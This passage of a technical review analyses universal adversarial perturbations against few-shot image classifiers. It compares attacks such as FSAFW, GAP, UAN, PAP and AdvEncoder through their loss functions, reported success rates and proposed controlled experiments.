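where $J_i$ is the Jacobian of layer $i$. The solution is a generalised singular vector, the input direction that a matrix stretches most. With $q=10$, the usual limit of 10 and only 64 images, their best patterns fooled VGG-16 on 52% of 50,000 ImageNet images, VGG-19 on 60% and ResNet50 on 44%. Sixty-four images can represent at most 64 of the thousand classes, so the patterns worked largely on classes that the attacker's images did not include. The networks had trained on all thousand, however, which makes this an easier case than few-shot learning.

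A little algebra extends the idea to novel classes. With a linear head, the difference between the scores of novel classes $a$ and $b$ is $(w_a-w_b)^\top f_e(x)$, apart from any constant. Its gradient with respect to the image is

$$J(x)^\top (w_a-w_b)$$

The user's classification head supplies only the weights, and the encoder supplies $J$. Pixel directions that the encoder amplifies strongly therefore tend to have a large effect on the scores, whichever two classes the user wants to separate.

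Older geometric explanations attribute universal perturbations to the shape of a classifier's decision boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues collected the directions perpendicular to the boundary near many images and found that a small subspace contained most of them. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) gives a theorem explaining why the leading direction of such a subspace makes a good universal pattern. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) emphasizes curvature instead, and finds that universal patterns lie along shared directions in which the boundary is strongly positively curved. All three works study classifiers whose boundaries already exist, but a few-shot classifier has no boundaries until it receives the support set. The explanations therefore carry over only if the new boundaries inherit their shape from the encoder.

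None of this shows that the pattern moves different images' features in the same direction. Khrulkov and Oseledets' objective depends on the size of the feature change but not its direction, so two images whose features move equally far in opposite directions count as much as two whose features move together.

Yan and Tian (2025), in *Data-Free Universal Attack by Exploiting the Intrinsic Vulnerability of Deep Models*, build the common shift into their method, IntriUAP. They start from the fact that common nonlinear layers, such as ReLU activations and max-pooling, cannot increase the distance between two inputs. The most that a chain of layers can amplify a change is therefore at most the product of what its linear layers can do:

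$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\le\prod_k\|W_k\|$$

$W_k$ is the weight matrix of linear layer $k$, $\|W_k\|$ is its largest stretching factor, and $\mathrm{Lip}(f)$ is the largest stretching factor of the whole network. IntriUAP passes the pattern through the linear layers alone, so that $\delta_{k+1}=W_k\delta_k$. It adjusts the pattern to align with $v_k$, the direction each layer stretches most, by maximising $\sum_k|\langle\delta_k,v_k\rangle|$. This calculation uses no images, so the computed shift is the same for all images.

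The pattern fooled VGG-16 on 93.40% of ImageNet images, VGG-19 on 92.28% and AlexNet on 94.03%, so treating the shift as common evidently works well for these networks. It works less well for GoogleNet (60.42%), whose layers branch, and ResNet152 (65.47%), which has shortcuts around its layers. The networks that Hu and colleagues attacked are all ResNets. The theorem doesn't guarantee success on any network, because it gives only an upper limit. The direction in which one layer's output is largest also need not be the direction that the next layer stretches most.

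IntriUAP also worked without the final layers, as a few-shot attacker would need it to, since they don't have the user's classification head. With only the first half of AlexNet's parameters, it still fooled the network on 90.01% of images. Yan and Tian say in their abstract that losing half the linear layers lowers the fooling rate by only 4%. That matches their results for AlexNet and GoogleNet, but on VGG-16 the rate dropped from 93.40% to 67.10%.

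Some of this work points to the encoder's earliest layers. Khrulkov and Oseledets got better patterns from layers near the input, and the patterns resembled the edges that such layers detect. *TRM-UAP* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2023) attacks only shallow layers because their features are more generic than those of deeper layers. Images of novel classes have edges too, so attacking early layers should suit few-shot tasks. But PAP, which also targets early layers, had a success rate of only 44.39% in Hu and colleagues' test against Baseline, little more than half of FSAFW's. Disturbing early layers was not enough, at least in that test. PAP may have moved the features a long way in directions that don't separate the novel classes, or it may have moved them too little, and the success rates don't show which.

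### Patterns that drown out the picture

A different line of work treats the pattern as an image in its own right. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) fed VGG-19 a photograph, a universal pattern and the sum of the two. They then measured how closely the network's thousand class scores for the sum correlated with its scores for the photograph and for the pattern.

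When a pattern designed to make everything look like a sea lion was added to a photograph, the classifier's scores for the combined image correlated strongly with its scores for the pattern alone and hardly at all with those for the photograph alone. Random noise had the opposite effect. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the correlation with the photograph's scores stayed at 0.91. Zhang and colleagues conclude that universal patterns contain dominant features and that "images behave like noise to them". The effect was weaker for patterns with no chosen target, the kind Hu and colleagues make. The main analysis also uses a single photograph.

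If the photographs are only a noisy background, it shouldn't matter much which ones the attacker uses. Zhang and colleagues tested this on GoogleNet and averaged the results over eight target classes. The network classified 59.9% of test images as the target class when the patterns were made with ImageNet photographs, and between 58.9% and 60.0% when they were made with three other photograph collections. Patterns made with plain white images or Gaussian noise did worse, so the background needs some of the structure of real photographs.

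Class-wise patterns test the idea more directly. In *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021) made a separate pattern for each class, using only images from that class. They report that such a pattern "still attacks other classes very effectively", though they give no figures for it. We would expect this result if the patterns caused a common shift. But several of the same researchers had earlier designed class-discriminative patterns, which attack a chosen group of classes and have little effect on the rest, so not every pattern shifts all images equally.

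When Benz and colleagues made one pattern for all ten classes of CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 94.9% to 20.9%, and every class lost accuracy except "bird". In the two-dimensional example, the class in the direction of the shift also keeps its accuracy. A shift towards "bird" would explain the result if the pattern caused one, but Benz and colleagues don't report which classes the misclassified images were assigned to.

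Zhou and colleagues plotted the feature vectors of clean and perturbed images from five classes, using an encoder trained without labels. Under an ordinary universal pattern, some perturbed images moved but stayed within their own class, while others left it but were classified correctly again after fine-tuning. Under AdvEncoder, whose training loss pushes perturbed features away from clean ones, the perturbed images of all classes formed a separate cluster far from the clean images. The plots use t-SNE, which reduces many dimensions to two and tends to keep close neighbours together. It doesn't preserve long distances or directions, so the plots show that perturbed images gather together but not that they all moved the same way.

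### A common shift or a common destination

The cluster and the dominant features suggest an effect slightly different from the shift in the two-dimensional example. A pure shift moves all the feature vectors by the same amount, so the differences between classes remain. A pattern that overpowers the picture moves all the vectors to nearly the same place, which erases those differences. Both effects cause errors on novel classes, but only a pure shift would cancel if the support images carried the pattern too. If the pattern erased the differences completely, the classifier couldn't tell any of the support and query images apart, and accuracy would stay near 20%.

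Two numbers would help to separate these cases. Let $d_i=f_e(x_i+\delta)-f_e(x_i)$ be the shift of query $i$. The common share of the movement is

$$R=\frac{\big\|\frac1n\sum_i d_i\big\|^2}{\frac1n\sum_i\|d_i\|^2}$$

which is 1 if all the queries move identically and close to 0 if their movements cancel. A high $R$ is compatible with both cases, because vectors that converge on a distant point also move in similar directions. The other number is the spread of the perturbed vectors around their own mean, compared with the spread of the clean ones. A pure shift leaves it unchanged, and erasure shrinks it towards zero.

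None of these studies reports either number for novel classes in few-shot tasks. Hu and colleagues come closest to the right setting, but they report only success rates, and they report no test in which the support images also carry the pattern. Anyone with the pattern and the encoder could run that test and compute both numbers without further training.

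## Why do ordinary universal perturbations do worse on novel classes?

A universal pattern can transfer to novel classes because the encoder is shared, but older attacks lose much of their strength on those classes. Hu and colleagues tested two of them, GAP and UAN, on few-shot classifiers. Both attacks create a pattern by fooling one finished classifier, which the user of a few-shot system later replaces. Hu and colleagues attribute the loss to two changes, which they call the task shift and the semantic shift. Both explanations are plausible, but their main comparison also changes the networks, the number of classes and the attacker's images, all of which matter a great deal.

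### Two attacks that need a finished classifier

GAP's generator learns from the victim classifier $f$ in the usual way, but with a logarithm in the loss:

$$-\log H\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

where $H$ is the cross-entropy against the true label $y$. The logarithm makes each further increase in the error count for less. Poursaeed and colleagues also tried steering each image towards the class that the classifier found least likely, and the results were about as good.

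UAN is short for universal adversarial network. Hayes and Danezis (2017), in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, feed their generator 100 random numbers and use a different loss. If $c_0$ is the class that the classifier predicts for the clean image, the loss is

$$\log f(x+\delta)_{c_0}-\max_{i\neq c_0}\log f(x+\delta)_i+\alpha\|\delta\|_p$$

The first two terms measure how far the original class's score exceeds the highest score among the other classes, and they turn negative once another class scores higher. Hayes and Danezis stop rewarding the generator at that point, so training concentrates on images that the classifier still assigns to their original class. The last term penalises large patterns, with weight $\alpha$.

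Both losses need probabilities for a fixed list of classes, so neither attack has a result against R2D2, ProtoNet or DN4.

GAP's need for a true label causes another difficulty. Hu and colleagues write that both $x$ and $y$ come from the proxy dataset. CIFAR-FS has 64 training classes, as many as mini-ImageNet has base classes, but the two sets of classes don't correspond. If CIFAR-FS labels were used directly with the mini-ImageNet head, the loss would push predictions away from a class unrelated to the image. The generator could then reduce its loss on many images just by making the classifier more confident in its original prediction. UAN avoids this problem by using the classifier's own prediction in place of a label. ANIL's head has only five outputs, so the 64 labels can't be used with it unchanged. Hu and colleagues don't explain how they handled the labels for either head, so GAP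 may have been at a disadvantage in their tests for a reason unrelated to novel classes.

### The size of the fall

Hu and colleagues compare GAP's results with its average of 89.43% in its original setting. With CIFAR-FS as the proxy, GAP scored 47.71% on 1-shot tasks and 40.94% on 5-shot tasks against Baseline, the model with a fine-tuned head, and 66.47% and 64.23% against ANIL. They describe this as a reduction of at least 25%, which is correct relative to the original average. The falls range from 23 to 48 percentage points.

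They give no starting figure for UAN, but Hayes and Danezis report that, under the same $\ell_\infty$ limit of 10, it gave three ImageNet classifiers error rates of 84.6%, 88.1% and 77.1%, about 83% on average. In the few-shot tests, UAN scored 52.27% and 46.09% against Baseline, and 43.64% and 42.23% against ANIL. So the fall occurs with UAN as well as GAP.

The GAP comparison exaggerates the drop, though. The two results come from different networks, as well as different size limits and numbers of classes. Two of the three networks behind the 89.43% figure are VGGs, which GAP fooled much more often than ResNet152, while the few-shot victim was a ResNet12. Using only the ResNet152 figure of 79.5% would lower the starting point by about ten percentage points, even with the same classes.

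The choice of network can matter even more than that. Poursaeed and colleagues made a pattern on ResNet152 that fooled VGG-16 on 31.9% of images, compared with 93.9% for a pattern made on VGG-16 itself. They used the same thousand ImageNet classes throughout, so novel classes can't explain the 62-point difference. A few-shot attacker has the victim's encoder and doesn't need to transfer a pattern between networks.

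GAP's low score against Baseline is a poor measure of how much the two shifts alone weaken an attack. Before adding any remedy for the shifts, Hu and colleagues built a starting version of their own attack, FSAFW. It faced the same shifts as GAP because it used the same Baseline victim, CIFAR-FS images and 64-way head, yet it scored 65.07% on 1-shot tasks and 61.73% on 5-shot tasks, 17 and 21 points higher than GAP. The starting version used a different generator network and left out the logarithm. The logarithm is unlikely to explain the gap, since putting it back into the later version of FSAFW changed the success rate by less than a point. The generator or some detail of its training seems a more likely cause.

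### Fewer classes and a new classifier

The task shift is the change in the classifier, and in the number of classes and examples, between making the pattern and using it. A pattern made using the 64-way head succeeds if it makes any of the 63 wrong classes score higher than the right one. A five-way task has only four wrong classes, all of them new. If the pattern worked by pushing images towards one particular base class, the new task may have no class in that direction.

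To test this, Hu and colleagues collected 100 more images of each of mini-ImageNet's 64 training classes. They used these images to build tasks with 5 to 64 classes and 1 to 20 examples per class. The encoder had trained on all of these classes, so novelty could not explain differences between the tasks. They report that attack success fell as the tasks became less like the original 64-way problem. They show the results only as curves, on an axis from 40% to 85%.

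The experiment shows that the attack's success depends on the task. But there is more than one reason to expect success to rise with the number of classes, even if the task's resemblance to the original problem has no effect.

Part of the rise in success rate with more classes is arithmetic, because extra classes raise both the clean error and the error of a classifier reduced to chance. Suppose an attack removes exactly half of the above-chance accuracy from Li and colleagues' 1-shot results for five and twenty classes. The error under attack is then 59.2% with five classes and 81.3% with twenty. If success rate means error under attack, it has risen by 22 points, even though the attack removed the same share of above-chance accuracy each time. The clean error would probably rise more slowly on the familiar classes that Hu and colleagues used, so the effect in their curves may be smaller.

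Crowding has a similar effect, whichever measure of success is used. In the two-dimensional example with five prototypes on a circle, a shift of 0.5 changed no predictions. With ten prototypes on the same circle, 36 degrees apart, and a query on each, the same shift changes six of the ten predictions because each class has half as much room. All ten clean predictions were right, so the fooling rate, the attacked error and the loss rate all rise from 0% with five prototypes to 60% with ten.

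The results of Hayes and Danezis show the same tendency in a setting with no task shift. They attacked one VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10's ten classes and another trained on ImageNet's thousand. In each case they made and tested the pattern on the same classifier. The error under attack was 66.6% with ten classes and 84.6% with a thousand. Measured as normalised drops, which allow for clean accuracy and chance, the two attacks come out at 71% and 78%, so more than half of the 18-point gap disappears. (The images also differ in size, which may explain some of the rest.)

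Testing a pattern made through a five-way classifier on tasks with more classes would help to separate these explanations. If resemblance matters, the pattern's normalised drop should be largest on five-way tasks and shrink as classes are added. If crowding matters more, the pattern's effect should keep growing up to 64 classes, as it did for the pattern made through the 64-way head. Hu and colleagues varied the number of classes used to make the pattern, but tested only on five-way tasks.

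The effect of the number of examples is harder to interpret. GAP and UAN each attacked three kinds of victim trained on mini-ImageNet and three trained on tiered-ImageNet, and all twelve success rates on novel classes were lower with five examples per class than with one. The largest drop was 9.55 points, for UAN against Baseline++ on tiered-ImageNet. On the task-shift account, the attacks should do better on 5-shot tasks, because the original head learned from hundreds of images per class and a 5-shot task resembles that training more than a 1-shot task does.

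Whether this is evidence against the task shift depends on how the success rate is defined. If it is the error rate under attack, the lower scores may only reflect fewer errors on clean images, as GAP's normalised drops suggested. If it is a fooling rate, the simplest explanation is that better prototypes or head weights leave most queries further from a decision boundary. In that case, the benefit of a more accurate classifier outweighs whatever the attacker gains from a more familiar task.

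ANIL offers another rough test. Its head already has five outputs and the user only adjusts it, whereas a Baseline user discards the original head. The task shift should therefore be smaller for ANIL, and attacks should work better against it. GAP's results on 1-shot tasks fit this prediction. UAN's results contradict it for victims trained on mini-ImageNet but fit it for tiered-ImageNet, with 51.91% against ANIL and 40.34% against Baseline. ANIL's encoder was also trained differently, so even consistent results would not show that the head caused the difference.

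### The attacker's choice of images

The semantic shift is the change in image content and classes between the base, proxy and novel data. In their second experiment, Hu and colleagues kept the form of the task fixed and attacked a model trained on mini-ImageNet. They varied the images used to make the pattern and the images used to test it, taking each set from CIFAR-FS, mini-ImageNet or tiered-ImageNet. The attack succeeded less often as either set differed more from mini-ImageNet. They again plot the results without giving the values.

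Distance here is a matter of judgement, as they give no measure of it. CIFAR-FS also differs from the other two datasets in resolution. Its pictures are 32 by 32 pixels, so an attacker has to enlarge them to make a pattern for a classifier that takes 84 by 84. Enlarged pictures lack fine detail, whatever they show. A fair test would shrink the mini-ImageNet pictures to 32 by 32 pixels and enlarge them again before making the pattern. If success dropped to the CIFAR-FS level, resolution would be a better explanation than distance.

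Hu and colleagues also tried proxy datasets that differ much more from mini-ImageNet: bird photographs (CUB), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and handwritten characters (Omniglot). The victim models were trained on mini-ImageNet and tested on its novel classes in 5-way 1-shot tasks. All figures are success rates in percent.

| Proxy images | GAP, Baseline | GAP, ANIL | UAN, Baseline | UAN, ANIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
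| CIFAR-FS | 47.71 | 66.47 | 52.27 | 43.64 |
| CUB (birds) | 68.47 | 67.47 | 52.47 | 62.85 |
| Omniglot (characters) | 60.95 | 63.82 | 44.90 | 37.58 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 54.09 | 68.22 | 54.45 | 50.17 |

When the attacker uses bird photographs instead of CIFAR-FS images, GAP's success rate against Baseline rises by almost 21 points on 1-shot tasks and by 25 points on 5-shot tasks, from 40.94% to 65.91%. The victim, the attack and the tasks stay the same, so about half of the fall from 89.43% depends on which images the attacker used. Measured from the 82% that GAP reached under the same pixel limit, the 1-shot fall with bird photographs is about 14 points, compared with 42 in the headline comparison.

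The semantic shift can account for only some of the results in the table. Handwritten characters look least like mini-ImageNet, and they are the worst proxy in three of the four columns. But CIFAR-FS, which contains animals and everyday objects like mini-ImageNet, is a worse proxy than traffic signs in all four. Against Baseline, GAP even did 13 points better with handwritten characters than with CIFAR-FS.

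Each number comes from a single reported pattern, so the smaller differences, such as UAN's 0.2-point gain from birds against Baseline, may be chance. A 21-point gap probably isn't chance, but it is hard to be sure without repeated runs, because one generator may have trained badly. Bad training would also explain why GAP lags so far behind the starting version of FSAFW with CIFAR-FS.

The effect of changing the test images is also hard to interpret. With mini-ImageNet as the proxy and Baseline as the victim, GAP did slightly better on traffic signs (73.30%) than on birds (69.70%), although birds seem closer to what the encoder had learned. Each new dataset also has its own clean accuracy, which is unknown.

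### Changing one thing at a time

The two shifts are also hard to separate in principle. An experimenter can change the classifier without changing the classes, as in the first experiment. But a classifier for novel classes always needs a new head, so a semantic shift of this kind comes with a task shift. The way round this is to introduce the changes in order and keep the earlier ones in place. For Baseline, whose original head is available, the sequence could look like this:

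| Step | Images to classify | Classifier | New in this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fresh images of 64 base classes | Original 64-way head | Nothing |
| 2 | Fresh images of five base classes | Original head, using only those five outputs | Number of classes |
| 3 | The same images as in step 2 | New head fitted to a small support set | Head |
| 4 | Images of five novel classes | New head fitted to a small support set | Classes |

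The encoder, the pattern and the size limit would stay the same throughout. Averaging each step's results over many random sets of five classes would keep an easy or difficult set from distorting them. Each step would also need a measurement of clean accuracy and a random-noise control.

The fall between the first two steps would show the effect of having fewer classes. Hu and colleagues' first experiment combines this with the effect of a new head, because the user fits a new head for every task, whether it has five classes or 64. The fall between steps 3 and 4 would show the effect of novel classes when the user already has a five-way classifier. Repeating the sequence with several proxies, and several generators for each, would show how much the results depend on the attacker's images and on chance.

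GAP, UAN and the starting version of FSAFW could all go through the same four steps, so no new attack is needed. If their performance fell by similar amounts at the same step, that would be much better evidence for a general obstacle than comparing one average from ImageNet networks with one few-shot score.

### Perturbations in the support set

Attacks on support images also work less well when the setting changes, and researchers have tested some of the reasons more directly. These attacks damage the classifier itself, so their success rates aren't comparable with those of GAP and UAN.

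In *Detection of Adversarial Supports in Few-shot Classifiers Using Self-Similarity and Filtering*, Tan, Chong and colleagues (2020) tried to make a few-shot classifier mislabel queries from one chosen class. With full access to the model, they perturbed all five support images of that class. They drew different queries and other classes at each optimisation step, so the perturbations had to work in many tasks.

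They then tested the perturbations by keeping the attacked support images and drawing new queries and new sets of rival classes, and the success rate was very high. In a second test, they added the saved perturbations to newly drawn support images of the same class. The success rate was lower, although some classes remained highly vulnerable. The pattern held for both few-shot models they attacked, on mini-ImageNet and on CUB. Their charts give no exact values.

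Tan and colleagues point out that they had optimised the perturbations for the first situation only. This suggests that the attack still worked with new rival classes because it had been optimised over many sets of them, and did worse with new support images because it had been optimised on only one set. GAP and UAN train on many images but only one classifier, so by the same reasoning they should work better on a new image than on a new classifier. The comparison isn't exact, since the saved perturbations were fitted to five particular images and were never meant to be universal.

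An attack fitted more closely to one model can also lose more of its effect when the model changes. In *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners*, Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner (2022) attacked Simple CNAPs, a few-shot model that classifies by prototypes and can also rescale its encoder's features for each task. They optimised whole sets of support images together, tracking how each image changed the model's adaptation and, through it, the model's errors on a set of queries. They also tried a "swap attack", which needs less computation. It makes ordinary adversarial query images one at a time and puts them into the support set.

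On ImageNet tasks, with each pixel value free to change by 10% of its range, the jointly optimised images cut the attacked model's accuracy from 54.1% to 16.0%. The swap attack only managed 50.9%. Oldewage and colleagues then gave the same images to a model with a different encoder, which had trained on the same data under similar conditions. Its accuracy fell from 45.7% to 41.8% with the jointly optimised images and to 35.7% with the swap attack. The attack that was far stronger on the original model was the weaker one on the new model. (In other tests the two transferred about equally well.)

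They considered two explanations. The attack might have overfitted, relying on accidental details of the first model or of the other images in the support set, or the two models might have drawn their class boundaries in different places. To test for overfitting, they swapped clean images in and out of the support set during the attack, and in a separate test they randomly switched off parts of the encoder's adaptation. To test for mismatched boundaries, they relabelled the support images shown to the first model with the second model's predictions, which brought the two models' decisions closer together.

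These tests used CIFAR-100 images, with half of the support set poisoned and a much looser perturbation limit of 30% of the pixel range. The following figures are the share of the second model's clean accuracy that the attack removed.

| Attack on the first model | Jointly optimised images | Swap attack |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 28% | 25% |
| Clean images varied | 27% | 25% |
| Parts of the adaptation switched off, layer by layer | 31% | 20% |
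| Support images relabelled by the second model | 56% | 51% |

Relabelling roughly doubled the damage from both attacks, while the measures against overfitting made little difference to the jointly optimised images. Mismatch therefore looks like a more important cause than overfitting here. Even with relabelling, joint optimisation had no significant advantage over the swap attack.

The result makes it more plausible that the task shift is a cause of GAP's difficulties, because a new head also moves the class boundaries. But Oldewage and colleagues changed the encoder and kept the classes, the reverse of what GAP's attacker faces. Their best remedy also requires predictions from the target model, which an attacker working in advance can't get.

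## How is a perturbation made to work on tasks not yet known?

An attacker who has the encoder but not the user's classifier can make a perturbation in two ways. One is to ignore classifiers and disturb the encoder's features as much as possible. The other, used by Hu and colleagues' method FSAFW, is to invent few-shot tasks, build a classifier for each, and train a single perturbation to fool them all. Attacks on the encoder alone are older and simpler, and a very simple one does almost as well against one victim model.

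### Raising the early activations

Ban and Dong (2022), in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, expected users to fine-tune the whole encoder, which changes its weights after the attacker has made the pattern. They compared the weights of three encoders before and after fine-tuning and found that the layers nearest the input changed least. Those layers detect edges and textures, which photographs of all kinds contain. Their attack, PAP, therefore targets the first layer. The basic version minimises

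$$-\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\big\|f^{1}(x+\delta)\big\|_F^2\Big]$$

where $f^1$ is the output of the first layer and the squared norm adds up the squares of all its values. The pattern $\delta$ makes these values as large as it can, and needs no labels or classifier to do so.

One variant adds the second layer, with its own weight. Another adds images $n$ of pure Gaussian noise:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big\|f^{1}(x+\delta)\big\|_F^2+\lambda\big\|f^{1}(n+\delta)\big\|_F^2\Big]$$

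The mean and spread of the noise vary from draw to draw. Datasets differ in brightness and contrast, and the noise is meant to keep the pattern from depending on the brightness and contrast of the attacker's images. The attacker has to choose how widely the mean and spread vary. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) describes their range as close to the downstream task's own values, which would require the attacker to know something about the user's pictures.

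The noise variant caused an average error of 72.2% on a ResNet-101 encoder fine-tuned for ten different tasks, compared with 59.3% for the best older attack. Ban and Dong had advantages that a few-shot attacker lacks. They made the pattern from ImageNet, the encoder's own training data, and let each pixel value change by up to 12.75 instead of 10. They also evaluated each pattern at four points in its training and reported the best result.

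PAP did badly in Hu and colleagues' few-shot tests. One likely reason is that its choice of layer solves a problem these victims don't have. All six few-shot methods leave the encoder unchanged, so a disturbance in any layer survives. When Ban and Dong attacked different layers and tested on ImageNet itself, the middle layers gave the best results. The lowest layers were best only after fine-tuning for other tasks. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024), a study of pre-trained vision transformers, suggests that encoders trained with labels are weaker in their middle and deep layers, and newer encoders trained without labels in their shallow ones. Baseline's encoder trained with labels, so on this account too the first layer is a poor target. (The rule has exceptions. The same study attacks DINO, an encoder trained without labels, at layer 8.)

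The objective also makes little use of the attacker's images. Suppose the first layer is linear, with matrix $W$, and let $\bar x$ be the average image. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|W(x+\delta)\|^2=\mathbb{E}\,\|Wx\|^2+2\,(W\bar x)^\top W\delta+\|W\delta\|^2$$

The pattern affects only the last two terms, and those depend on the images only through their average. Real first layers aren't quite linear, but PAP's results fit the formula fairly well. When Hu and colleagues changed the proxy images from CIFAR-FS to birds, handwritten characters and traffic signs, PAP's success rate against Baseline stayed between 42.6% and 47.9%, while GAP's varied by 21 points. If the success rate counts every error, though, a pattern with almost no effect would give equally steady numbers.

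### Moving the features

AdvEncoder targets the encoder's final output. Zhou and colleagues train a generator with a loss of three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{adv}+5\,\mathcal{L}_{hfc}+\mathcal{L}_{q}$$

The first part compares the perturbed image with clean ones. In the notation used for prototypes, with $D$ for cosine similarity, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{adv}=\log\frac{e^{D(f_e(x_i+\delta),\,f_e(x_i))/\tau}}{\sum_{j\neq i}e^{D(f_e(x_i+\delta),\,f_e(x_j))/\tau}}$$

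This is a contrastive loss. The generator can improve its objective by making the perturbed image's features less like those of its own clean version, which reduces the numerator, or more like those of other clean images, which increases the denominator. The constant $\tau$, called the temperature, sets how strongly the most similar images dominate the sum.

Zhou and colleagues worried that this would not be enough, because a perturbed image can move a long way in feature space and stay within its own class. They wanted something to stand in for the missing labels. Since networks rely heavily on texture, they chose the image's high-frequency content, meaning its fine detail, and rewarded the generator for changing it:

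$$\mathcal{L}_{hfc}=-\big\|\mathcal{H}(x+\delta)-\mathcal{H}(x)\big\|_2,\qquad \mathcal{L}_q=\|\delta\|_2$$

$\mathcal{H}$ is a filter that keeps only the fine detail, and $\mathcal{L}_q$ discourages large patterns.

These two terms are simpler than they look. Standard frequency filters are linear, so $\mathcal{H}(x+\delta)-\mathcal{H}(x)$ is just $\mathcal{H}(\delta)$, and the image drops out. If a share $h$ of the pattern's squared size is fine detail, the two terms together come to

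$$\big(1-5\sqrt h\big)\,\|\delta\|_2$$

which is negative as soon as $h$ exceeds 4%. From there on, the generator lowers its loss by making the pattern larger, and the fixed limit of 10 is what keeps the pattern faint. So for additive patterns the texture term amounts to a general preference for fine-grained noise. It doesn't depend on the encoder or on what the pictures show.

In an ablation, Zhou and colleagues found that removing the texture term weakened the attack, as did optimising the pattern directly without a generator. They show these results only as charts, for a downstream task with ten fixed classes. Hu and colleagues' few-shot results give the texture term less support. Against Baseline, AdvEncoder scored 76.68% on 1-shot tasks, while a generator trained only with the same type of contrastive loss (InfoNCE) scored 77.67%. The difference is small enough to be chance, but AdvEncoder's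 extra terms brought no visible benefit.

### Training on invented tasks

FSAFW gives the generator classifiers to fool. Hu and colleagues summarise it in four steps, which repeat throughout training.

1. Draw a random 5-way 1-shot task, with its support and query images, from the proxy dataset.
2. Run the clean support images through the victim's encoder and compute a prototype $c_k$ for each class.
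3. Add the generator's current pattern to the queries, run them through the encoder, and compare each with the five prototypes by cosine similarity. The cross-entropy $H$ measures how wrong the resulting probabilities are.
4. Change the generator's weights so that $H$ rises. The encoder's weights stay fixed.

In the earlier example, a query has similarities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 to the prototypes. If the first class is the right one, its probability is 28%, so $H$ is 1.27. If the pattern changes the similarities to 0.2, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7, the classifier assigns the query to the fifth class, the probability of the right class drops to 15%, and $H$ rises to 1.90.

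Each new task has different classes and therefore a different classifier. A weakness in one set of prototypes is useful only briefly, so the generator has to learn a pattern that works against many sets.

Written out for one query, the quantity that the generator minimises is

$$-H=\log\frac{e^{D(f_e(x+\delta),\,c_y)}}{\sum_{k}e^{D(f_e(x+\delta),\,c_k)}}$$

This is almost the same as AdvEncoder's contrastive term. AdvEncoder pushes a perturbed image away from its own clean features and towards the other images in the comparison, some of which may share its class. FSAFW instead pushes it away from another image of the same class and towards one image from each of four other classes, and it uses no temperature. The labels and task sampling therefore only determine which images to compare.

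### The logarithm and the smoothed labels

The finished method changes the loss to

$$-\log H\big(f_{proto}(f_e(x+\delta)),\,\hat y\big)$$

where $f_{proto}$ is the prototype classifier and $\hat y$ a smoothed label. The logarithm comes from GAP, whose designers, Poursaeed and colleagues, adopted it because it gave good results in experiments.

It multiplies each query's error signal by $1/H$. In the example above, the plain loss pushes down the similarity to the right class at a rate of $1-p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of that class. The rate is 0.72 for the clean query, which the classifier still gets right, and 0.85 for the perturbed query, which it already misclassifies. The plain loss therefore gives more weight to the query that is already misclassified. Dividing by $H$ changes the rates to 0.57 and 0.45, so training gives more weight to the query that the classifier still gets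 right.

This holds if the code takes the logarithm separately for each query, as the equation suggests. If the code first averages $H$ over a batch, the logarithm only changes the length of each training step. Adam, the optimiser that Hu and colleagues use, largely cancels such changes, so the logarithm would have very little effect.

A smoothed label takes a little weight from the right class and spreads it over all the classes. In the usual form, with an amount $\varepsilon$ and five classes,

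$$\hat y=(1-\varepsilon)\,y+\frac{\varepsilon}{5}$$

Hu and colleagues don't give their value of $\varepsilon$. They use smoothing so that the generator relies less on the proxy labels. In ordinary training, smoothing makes a classifier less confident. An attacker maximises the error instead of minimising it, so smoothing has the opposite effect and slightly rewards the generator for making the classifier confident in one wrong answer.

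For example, suppose $\varepsilon=0.1$, a common value, and a query's right class has a probability of 10%. If the other four classes share the remaining 90% equally, the smoothed cross-entropy is 2.24. If one wrong class has 60% and the other three wrong classes have 10% each, it is 2.27. Without smoothing, it is 2.30 in both cases. Smoothing therefore mildly favours sending each query to a single wrong class, which is a different effect from the one Hu and colleagues intended.

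### Taking the method apart

Hu and colleagues built FSAFW in stages from a simpler attack and tested each stage on the same victim, a Baseline model with a ResNet-12 encoder trained on mini-ImageNet. All figures are attack success rates in percent on five-way tasks with novel classes.

| Classifier used to make the pattern | Attacker's images | Loss | 1-shot | 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 64-way head | CIFAR-FS | $-H$ | 65.07 | 61.73 |
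| Linear head fitted to each invented task | CIFAR-FS | $-H$ | 70.87 | 68.87 |
| Linear head fitted to each invented task | mini-ImageNet base classes | $-H$ | 76.75 | 74.67 |
| Prototypes | CIFAR-FS | $-H$ | 80.04 | 77.69 |
| Prototypes | CIFAR-FS | $-\log H$ | 80.72 | 78.35 |
| Prototypes, smoothed labels | CIFAR-FS | $-\log H$ | 81.56 | 79.00 |

Replacing the original head with invented tasks raised the success rate by 5.8 points on 1-shot tasks and 7.1 on 5-shot tasks. Hu and colleagues attribute the gain to reducing the task shift, because the invented tasks resemble the user's. But the replacement also cut the number of classes from 64 to five and required the pattern to fool many classifiers instead of one. It may also have made the labels meaningful, because the outputs of a head fitted to CIFAR-FS images match those images' labels, while the original head's outputs do not.

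A 64-way head fitted to the 64 training classes of CIFAR-FS would separate these causes, because its labels would match but it would be the same size as the original head. If this head did as well as the five-way tasks, the gain would have little to do with the format of those tasks.

The next row uses the same linear heads, but with images from the encoder's own base classes, which a real attacker doesn't have. This gained almost six more points, and Hu and colleagues take it as evidence that images closer to the base data give a more transferable pattern. This comparison is cleaner than the previous one because the type of classifier stays the same, but the images still differ in sharpness as well as subject.

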